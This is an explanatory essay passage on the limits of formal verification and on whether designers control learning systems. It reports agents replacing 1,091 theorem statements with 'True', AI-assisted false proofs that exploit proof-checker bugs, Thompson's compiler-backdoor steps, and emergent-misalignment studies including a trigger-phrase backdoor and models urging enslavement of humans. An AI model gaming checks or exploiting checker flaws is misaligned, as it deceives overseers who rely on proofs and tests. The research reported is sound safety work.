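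EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. Each proof covers one entry point and establishes that, for any input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could have established this.

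RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a fault Claude found in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that testing can miss. Claude also found a counter that could fall below zero and cause a decompression program to write outside its allotted memory. It repaired faults and then proved the properties for the corrected code.

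The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They do depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time. They also show only that a program won't crash, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could have the same kind of proof.

Accounts of the proofs' length conflict. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives one figure, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines of Rocq. The discrepancy should have little effect on trust in the result, because nobody could read either amount. Rocq's checker accepted the proofs, and it checks long proofs step by step, just as it does short ones.

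### Signal

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents announced in November 2026, verified the core code of the Signal protocol, which encrypts private messages. It proved something more ambitious than the absence of crashes. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and produced more than six million lines of Lean.

The proof concerns libsignal, the library that the Signal app uses, after compilation for Arm processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of the proof cover the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the individual instructions in the compiled program. The connection matters because the code for a secure protocol can still be insecure.

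Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the researchers' proofs cover the exchange in which two people first agree on a secret key and the mechanism that keeps replacing their keys as they talk. The proofs show that messages stay confidential, that the participants are who they claim to be, and that some protection survives if an attacker temporarily gains access to a device.

The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that it does not justify, which contain the specifications and the description of how the machine works. These lines are less than half a per cent of the total but three times the length of seL4's C code, and an error in them could make the proof worthless. The basic cryptographic operations are also outside the proof. The researchers assumed, without proving it, that each one satisfies a contract consisting of a precondition and a postcondition. Some assumptions concern unsettled mathematics.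 Libnanews notes that the initial key exchange protects confidentiality against quantum computers but still relies on an older kind of cryptography to prove the participants' identities.

The researchers also tested whether their specifications could detect real faults. They took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, ETV Bharat reports, the system produced a checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is much better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might mean only that the agents had not tried hard enough. It also shows that the specifications were not empty, since the faulty code would have satisfied an empty specification. However, the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers already knew about both.

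They found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project, and that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. The four weeks are therefore good evidence only about speed.

### Deciding what to prove

In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, the DeepMind researchers conclude that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and say that most of their effort on the project went into specifications. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that at this smaller company too, writing the statements that everyone had to trust was harder than producing the proofs. Kleppmann had predicted this shift a year earlier and considered it progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by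 hand.

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem states what it was meant to state. When Wang and colleagues had agents translate the definitions and theorems of the CompCert compiler, the code compiled, but an audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Because "True" can always be proved, the checker would have accepted proofs of all 1,091, even though they would have shown nothing about the compiler. The auditors caught the problem because they could compare the translations with the original theorems, but a team specifying a new program has no originals to compare against.

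Using AI to write specifications as well as proofs makes this more dangerous. In an interview quoted in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, compares it to letting AI take exams it has written itself. His team used AI models to help draft the Signal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. But even experts can only judge the risks that occur to them. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

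Keles concludes that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say "formally verifying X properties of Y" and list what the proof assumes and leaves out. When a proof took years, readers could reasonably assume that its authors had chosen a property worth proving, because their reputations depended on it and other researchers examined the work closely. Even then, he notes, the verified systems had bugs. Now that a proof may cost a few hundred dollars, its existence is no longer a sign that anyone thought carefully about what to prove.

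News coverage of the Signal proof supports him. ETV Bharat announced in a headline that AlphaProof Code had proved that the encryption of Signal and WhatsApp "works", but the proof covers only one library, compiled for one type of processor. The researchers were more careful, and Keles credits both DeepMind and Anthropic with stating the limits of their results.

He also doubts that correctness is a meaningful property of every kind of software. A database has a fairly clear job that engineers can specify. The closer software is to its users, the more its quality depends on taste and on what particular people want, and the less a specification can capture.

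Keles's rule also applies to the tank's limiting code, although the code's job is even clearer than a database's. The proof shows that for any reading m up to 90.5 and any proposed power between 0 and 1, the code outputs a power between 0 and (90.5 − m)/5. Calling the tank "verified" would suggest that someone had proved something about how hot the liquid gets, but the proof does not cover the liquid's actual temperature.

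## What a proof takes on trust in checkers, compilers and hardware

Even the narrow claim about heater power depends on things nobody has proved. The proof covers three lines of code, but the tank's processor runs a compiled program. A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct without proving it.

*Trust*, a guide to what users of Lean rely on, reproduces a list by Mario Carneiro, who develops proof checkers. Anyone who accepts a Lean proof assumes that Lean's logic contains no contradiction, that the checker follows that logic, and that the operating system and hardware under the checker work properly. Anyone who runs a compiled Lean program also assumes that two compilers correctly translated it, first from Lean into C and then from C into machine instructions. Carneiro's list also includes "cosmic rays messing with your output". A similar problem led Airbus to recall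 thousands of aircraft in 2025.

### Code outside the proof

Bugs are most likely in code that nobody tried to prove correct. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, in Lean and proved that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break the program with fuzz tests. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. In about 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the proved code but found two bugs elsewhere.

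One was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's list of contents, and the agents had proved nothing about that part. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several billion gigabytes could crash the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, with the extra 24 for its own records. It computes this sum with 64 binary digits, so results above 2^64 − 1 wrap around and start again from 0. If a file gives n as 2^64 − 1, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program writes the file's contents into them and over whatever is stored after them. Every version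 of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. The proofs about lean-zip were still valid, but they assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

The clean result for the proved code is impressive, but it isn't due to the theorems alone. The Lean language prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three systems that spread their work over several machines, each with a machine-checked proof, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification. None were in the proved protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate.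 Testers could therefore concentrate on the unproved code, the specifications and the tools, and a toolkit that the team built for this purpose could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

People may also disagree about what counts as verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both companies could be right if Symbolic Software is counting every bug in a library known as verified and CE Labs is counting only bugs in the functions that have proofs, but either kind of bug can leak a user's messages.

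### The proof checker

A bug in the proof checker is more serious, because it can make every statement provable. Suppose a checker accepts both a statement A and its negation. Since A is true, "A or B" is true for any statement B. But A is also false, so B must be true. The checker would therefore accept a proof that a tank is safe and a proof that it is unsafe.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's official checker, called the kernel, accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

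*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains the bug. Lean users can define new types of data, including types nested inside other types. To process a nested definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary version of it and checks that. If the definition included a parameter that it never used, the auxiliary version omitted the parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. The disproof supplied an invalid expression there and derived a contradiction from it.

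Nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one field from a record, and this bug let the hidden expression through. Nanoda had received a fix about a week earlier, so the disproof passed only the older version.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) advises people who check untrusted proofs to update both checkers and promises more investment in testing and in independent checkers.

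It is suspicious that one proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one of which had just become public. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but de Moura can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that AI models had simply become good enough to find such bugs. Other discoveries that summer support his suggestion. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes several more, including one reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models.

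Selsam's bug shows how subtle these faults can be. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal. Its test never treats different expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its results and combined them, so after finding that a equals b and b equals c, it accepted that a equals c without running the test. Every stored result was true, but the result of the same comparison could now depend on what the kernel had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency in two different ways to prove a contradiction.

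Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reaction to the Collatz case, points out that people have found comparable bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so Lean is not unusually unreliable. A proof written in good faith is also unlikely to trigger such a bug. The definition in the Collatz disproof had to go straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that people normally use would have rejected it.

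The risk is greater when the proof comes from an AI model trained to get proofs accepted. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement separately, and comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the proof's code can do to the rest of the computer. Comparator then passes the proof to one or more checkers and confirms that it proves that statement. The July bug defeated this procedure, which is the strictest that Lean's developers recommend.

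### The compiler

A false proof can get through even when Lean's kernel has no bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates this with a few lines of Lean. A genuine Lean proof of the theorem, which Anthropic had announced shortly before, takes 13 million lines.

The trick depends on the two ways Lean can do a calculation inside a proof. It can work through the calculation step by step from its definitions, or it can compile and run it, which is much faster. Trail of Bits, a security company, found a case where the two methods give different results. When a calculation extracts a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely distant position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction,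 including Fermat's Last Theorem.

A careful reader could have spotted the problem, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and this theorem's list includes the result of the compiled calculation. Lean's developers fixed the most dangerous part of the bug within about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more disturbing possibility in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler could add a secret fault to a program whose source code is perfectly clean, and nobody could find the cause by reading any source code at all. The attack takes three steps:

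1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognises the program that checks users' passwords and adds a secret password whenever it compiles that program.
2. Make a further change so that the compiler also recognises its own source code, and adds both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. Compile this altered source code once, and then delete the changes from it.

The compiler's source code is clean again, but the compiled version is still altered and produces another altered compiler whenever someone uses it to compile the clean source code. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. An altered compiler could likewise make the tank's limiting code allow full power at any temperature, and the proof about the source code would still be correct.

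In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a reply, which he called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler, written independently of the first. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler.

1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, B. Its instructions differ from A's, because T translates differently, but it should behave as s prescribes.
2. Compile s with B, and separately compile s with A.
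3. Compare the two results bit by bit.

If A corresponds to its source code, A and B behave identically, so they must produce identical output from the same source code. If A contains Thompson's attack, its output will contain the attack too, and B's will not. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and found a match. The method also detected a compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. T can be a poor compiler, or even contain a different attack, as long as it does not contain the same one. Compilation must be repeatable, so a compiler that writes the date into its output would fail the comparison even if it contained no attack. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, which may still have ordinary bugs.

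Compiler bugs also matter for proof checkers. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reported that Anthropic's researchers had found several dozen faults in how the Rust compiler enforces the language's safety rules. One fault let the compiler accept supposedly safe code that used memory after releasing it. The proof checker Nanoda is written in Rust, so its trusted base includes this compiler, although there is no sign that any of these faults affected it.

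A verified compiler such as CompCert removes most of the risk of accidental mistranslation, but another compiler has to compile CompCert. Proofs about compiled code, such as AlphaProof Code's, don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they rely on a description of the processor that the real hardware may not match.

### The hardware

Suppose the tank's computer stores the sensor reading as eight binary digits. A reading of 88 is 01011000, or 64 + 16 + 8. If a fault flips the second digit, the stored reading becomes 24. The limiting code computes a limit of (90.5 − 24)/5 = 13.3, which is far above full power, so it allows full power and the liquid can reach 92 °C one step later. The code still did what the proof guarantees, because 24 satisfies the precondition and the output is below 13.3.

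Engineers call a hardware error silent data corruption when the computer gives no sign of it. It can come from a passing particle, which flips a digit once, or from a manufacturing defect, which can make a processor repeat the same mistake for months. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) traces missing files at Facebook to a single processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. A program that decompressed files used such calculations to work out file sizes, and when it got 0 it wrote no file.

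Defects like this are rare in any one machine, but a data centre has so many machines that they are common there. *Cores That Don't Count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reports a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 3.61 per 10,000 among more than a million processors at Alibaba. Large AI training runs use so many chips that the problem occurs regularly. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, counting only the cases its engineers noticed.

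In the best-known recent case, on 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark for JetBlue suddenly pitched down without any command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls in many A320-family aircraft. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service.

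European regulators said a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons may have been a contributing factor, and ordered airlines to fix the affected units before carrying passengers again. Most aircraft needed only an older version of the software, which took a few hours to install, while some needed new hardware. Since the older software ran on the same kind of computer, it was probably better at detecting or tolerating corrupted data. If so, the failure resulted from both design and bad luck.

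The source of the radiation is less certain than Airbus suggested. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar radiation levels were normal that day and suggested that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was responsible. A single flipped digit leaves little physical evidence, so investigators may never confirm either explanation.

### Redundancy and shared faults

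Engineers can protect a system against a faulty unit by giving the same job to three units and following the majority. Suppose each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two units fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together these give

P(failure) = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.001, the majority fails about 3 times in a million, which is less than 1/300 as often as a single unit. The device that counts the votes can fail too, and this design has no backup for it. If it fails once in a million, the total failure rate rises to about 4 in a million.

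The larger weakness is the assumption that units fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each unit's faults are shared and strike all three units at once. The chance of a shared fault is 0.0001. Each unit also has a 0.0009 chance of failing on its own, which adds about 3 × 0.0009², or 2.4 in a million. The total is about 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times worse than if all faults were independent. Adding more units barely helps. With five, the failure rate from independent faults falls to about 1 in 100 million, but shared faults still cause a failure 1 time in 10,000.

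If three processors run the same limiting code, any bug in it is a shared fault, just as Ariane 5's backup unit failed in the same way as the main one. An obvious solution is to have separate teams write separate versions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently.

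Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007, but two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. In two of the cases, eight versions failed at once.

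By these figures, an average group of three versions, voting by majority, would have failed about 37 times in a million. That is 19 times better than an average single version, so writing several versions was worthwhile, but the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the failures had been independent.

In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found two reasons why separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Sometimes different programmers made the same mistake, because part of the problem was hard for everyone. In other cases they made different mistakes that happened to affect the same unusual inputs. Separating the teams prevents neither, because the difficulty is in the problem itself.

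Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for using several proof checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The bugs of 2026 support this only partly. *Lean4Lean*, a checker written in Lean, shared the kernel's Collatz bug because it had copied the kernel's handling of nested definitions. Nanoda caught Selsam's bug but accepted a false proof based on another of the August bugs, which Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean did not have. No single alternative caught every bug, though up-to-date versions of both would probably have caught all three.

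Proof checking has one advantage over flying an aircraft, because a person checking a proof can wait and insist that every checker accept it. The flight computers must always choose some position for the elevators, so they need a majority. According to the documentation for comparator on Reservoir, when Nanoda is used alongside the official kernel, only one of them has to be correct. If two checkers each independently accepted a false proof with probability p, both would accept it with probability p².

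However, this calculation is misleading when someone is looking for a false proof that will pass. An AI model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. The risk then depends on whether any input fools all the checkers at once, however rare such inputs are. The Collatz disproof was such an input, even though the two bugs behind it were unrelated.

Researchers have responded by proving things about the checkers themselves. *Lean4Lean* includes proofs that parts of its kernel are correct, and the checker runs only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community checked Alpöge's proof with several programs, two of which, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This is an improvement, but it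 doesn't eliminate trust, because some checker has to accept the proof about the checker. The logician Kurt Gödel also showed that no consistent logic of this kind can prove itself free of contradictions, so a proof that it is must assume something stronger.

Repeated compilation also supports the Riemann proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that dozens of people compiled it and got the same file, and that an isolated build at MIT matched byte for byte. It is therefore very unlikely that a defective processor produced the result. Andrew Sutherland, who did the checks at MIT, put the chance of something being wrong at approximately zero.

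All the checkers receive the same theorem statement, so an error in it affects them all. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement fits on one line and was already in Lean's standard mathematical library before Alpöge used it. The risk is much greater for the Signal proof, which has far longer specifications.

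## Does the designer's programming still determine what a learning system does?

The proof about the tank covers only the code that limits the heater, even with a sound checker, a trustworthy compiler and a working processor. The controller that proposes the power is learned, and no line of its code specifies what to do at 88 °C. People have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a machine can do anything its designers did not put into it, and much of the argument comes from treating four different claims as one.

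### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace's claim was about where the engine's instructions come from. Readers often take it to mean that a computer cannot surprise its programmer, but she expected the engine to produce results that nobody knew. One of her examples was the Moon's orbit. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 numbers that describe its irregularities, and these agreed exactly on only 101. She wrote that nobody needed to have worked out a formula before the engine did, as long as somebody knew the series of operations.

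Turing (1950) replied to the version of the objection that machines can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what they would do in a hurried and slipshod way. He thought that people who believed machines could not do this were assuming that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried.

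That program was fixed and unpredictable only from the outside, since a person with its text and enough patience could have worked out any reply by hand. Turing's other proposal went further. He suggested writing a simple program that could learn, instead of programming an adult mind, and then educating it with rewards, punishments and orders in a symbolic language. A punishment would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward would make them more likely. He added that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which made Lovelace's remark a strange description of such a machine.

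### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) explains how such programs work. The simplest kind gives a numerical weight to factors such as pieces lost and mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically stops to search the record of past games for the weights that best match the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Samuel's program could beat him.

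Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, concluded that learning machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. He did not claim that their behaviour had no cause, and he allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country in the process.

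Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In the part reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

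Samuel's own program consistently beat him, which made it awkward evidence for this view. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports his explanation that the machine's memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still accuses people who shared Wiener's view of blaming the computer for human failings.

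The two men disagreed about few facts. Every move the checkers program made followed from rules Samuel had written, and he could not have foreseen those moves. His argument is weak where it relies on "subsidiary intentions". A programmer who sets up a search for winning weights intends the program to win, but he does not thereby intend each weight it finds or every flaw that comes with those weights. Samuel's argument would also imply that the owner of the bottle factory intended to go bankrupt.

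Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of people. At the time, researchers were building devices such as the Perceptron, in which successful responses automatically strengthened connections between artificial neurons. Burck reports that Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain this way was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also expected progress to depend on a better understanding of thinking, which would bring better control. This part of his case has held up worst, because today's language models, though not copies of the brain, descend from the Perceptron, and their abilities have grown much faster than anyone's understanding of how they work.

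### Four claims

Someone who says that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to do could mean any of the following:

- **Causation:** the program, together with its data and inputs, causes everything the system does.
- **Uniqueness:** the same program with the same data and inputs always behaves in the same way.
- **Prediction:** the designer can tell in advance what the system will do.
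- **Intention:** the system does what the designer wanted.

A program can cause a system's behavior without allowing only one possible behavior, because it can take random numbers from electrical noise. Even when only one behavior is possible, the designer may have no practical way to predict it. For example, nobody knows whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever find one. Behavior can also be predictable without being intended. Anyone who read the specification of Ariane 5's measuring unit could have predicted that its processor would shut down after an error, but nobody wanted that to happen in flight.

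A designer can also intend a result without being able to predict how the program will achieve it. Samuel wanted a checkers program that played better than he did, and he got one. He could not have predicted all its moves, because then he could have played just as well himself.

Samuel infers intention from causation. People who excuse an AI system's bad behaviour by saying that nobody programmed it to do that often make the opposite mistake, treating unintended behaviour as if it had no cause. They are right that nobody intended the behaviour, but it still had causes in the code, the data and the training, and engineers can look for them.

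### From code to answer

A language model shows where each claim holds. Building one starts with a small amount of written code. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines a language model in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. It can produce a close copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million learned numbers. All four claims hold for these 600 lines about as well as they do for other software. A programmer can work out what each line does and recognise a bug in it. But the lines only describe how to multiply, add and adjust numbers, and contain nothing about history, medicine or explosives.

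All of that comes from the data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read them all, assuming a token averages three-quarters of a word. Developers choose and filter this text in bulk, so they can't know everything in it. Causation still holds, but the causes now include millions of writers who had never heard of the model. Prediction and intention are already weaker, because nobody can foresee or intend the effects of text that nobody on the project has read.

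The training objective is the designers' own choice. In the first stage of training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss L is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If p is 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if p rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Training changes each number w in the model slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss:

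new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η (eta) sets the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w. In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers. Every adjustment follows from a formula that somebody wrote. But the formula rewards likely text or highly rated answers, while the designers want true and harmless ones. The objective is a substitute for their intention, as the rules of the war game were in Wiener's example.

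Training produces a set of learned numbers, but the objective and the data do not determine a single set. Training usually begins with random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same code on the same data produce different models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random choices made during this training. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. But on sentences that tested whether they recognised, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

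Both the best and the worst copy were consistent with everything the designers had specified. Two tank controllers trained only on readings below 80 °C could likewise agree on all of those readings but propose opposite actions at 88 °C. Recording the random choices lets designers repeat a training run and get the same model, at least on the same hardware and with the same order of arithmetic, but it doesn't tell them which kind of model they have. They generally can't find out by reading the model's numbers either, although mathematicians can prove limited properties of some trained networks.

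The last step turns the numbers into an answer. For each possible next token the model computes a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p = e^(z/τ) / (the sum of e^(z/τ) over all tokens)

The setting τ (tau) is called temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent when τ is 1 and 88 per cent when τ is 0.5. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Operators choose this randomness because it makes the text more varied. If they set τ to zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer.

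### Different answers at zero randomness

In practice, the designer's programming often does not determine what a learning system does. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated the reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

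Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A server running a language model processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chips divide up long sums. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. The resulting token scores usually differ only in their last digits, which affects the choice of token only when two are nearly tied. But once one token differs, everything after it can change too.

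The answer depended on an input the user could not see, the number of other people using the server. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish their work. He and colleagues found that this was not the problem, because the same batch gave the same result every time, and in that sense uniqueness had never failed.

They fixed the problem by rewriting three of the model's basic operations so that the sums for each request always run in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix made the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new code and 42 with an improved version.

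Repeatability helps anyone who wants to guarantee a system's behaviour, because engineers can reproduce a failure exactly and study it. Each test result also remains valid for that version of the model and that input. But a repeatable model can give the same wrong answer every time, and earlier tests don't guarantee how it will respond to a new input, even one that differs only by an extra comma.

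### Emergent misalignment

A more serious failure concerns what a model learns from its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. The answer in every example contained code with a security flaw and no warning to the user. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

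On eight such questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some of these answers, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The researchers had selected the eight questions, which probably makes 20 per cent a high estimate. On a larger set that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. A second AI model judged the answers, so the exact figures depend on its scoring.

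The experiment's comparison groups narrow down the cause of the misalignment. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so extra training on programming alone was not the cause. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but it did not become misaligned when the user in its training examples asked for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This model had learned to write the same code as the misaligned one, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the code's purpose.

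The researchers also trained a model on examples in which requests containing a trigger phrase were answered with insecure code and all other requests with secure code. Without the phrase, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With the phrase, it gave them more often than the model from the main experiment did. A tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have missed the problem.

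*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, identified a pattern of internal activity and linked it to toxic characters in the model's original training text. Strengthening the pattern made answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the misalignment.

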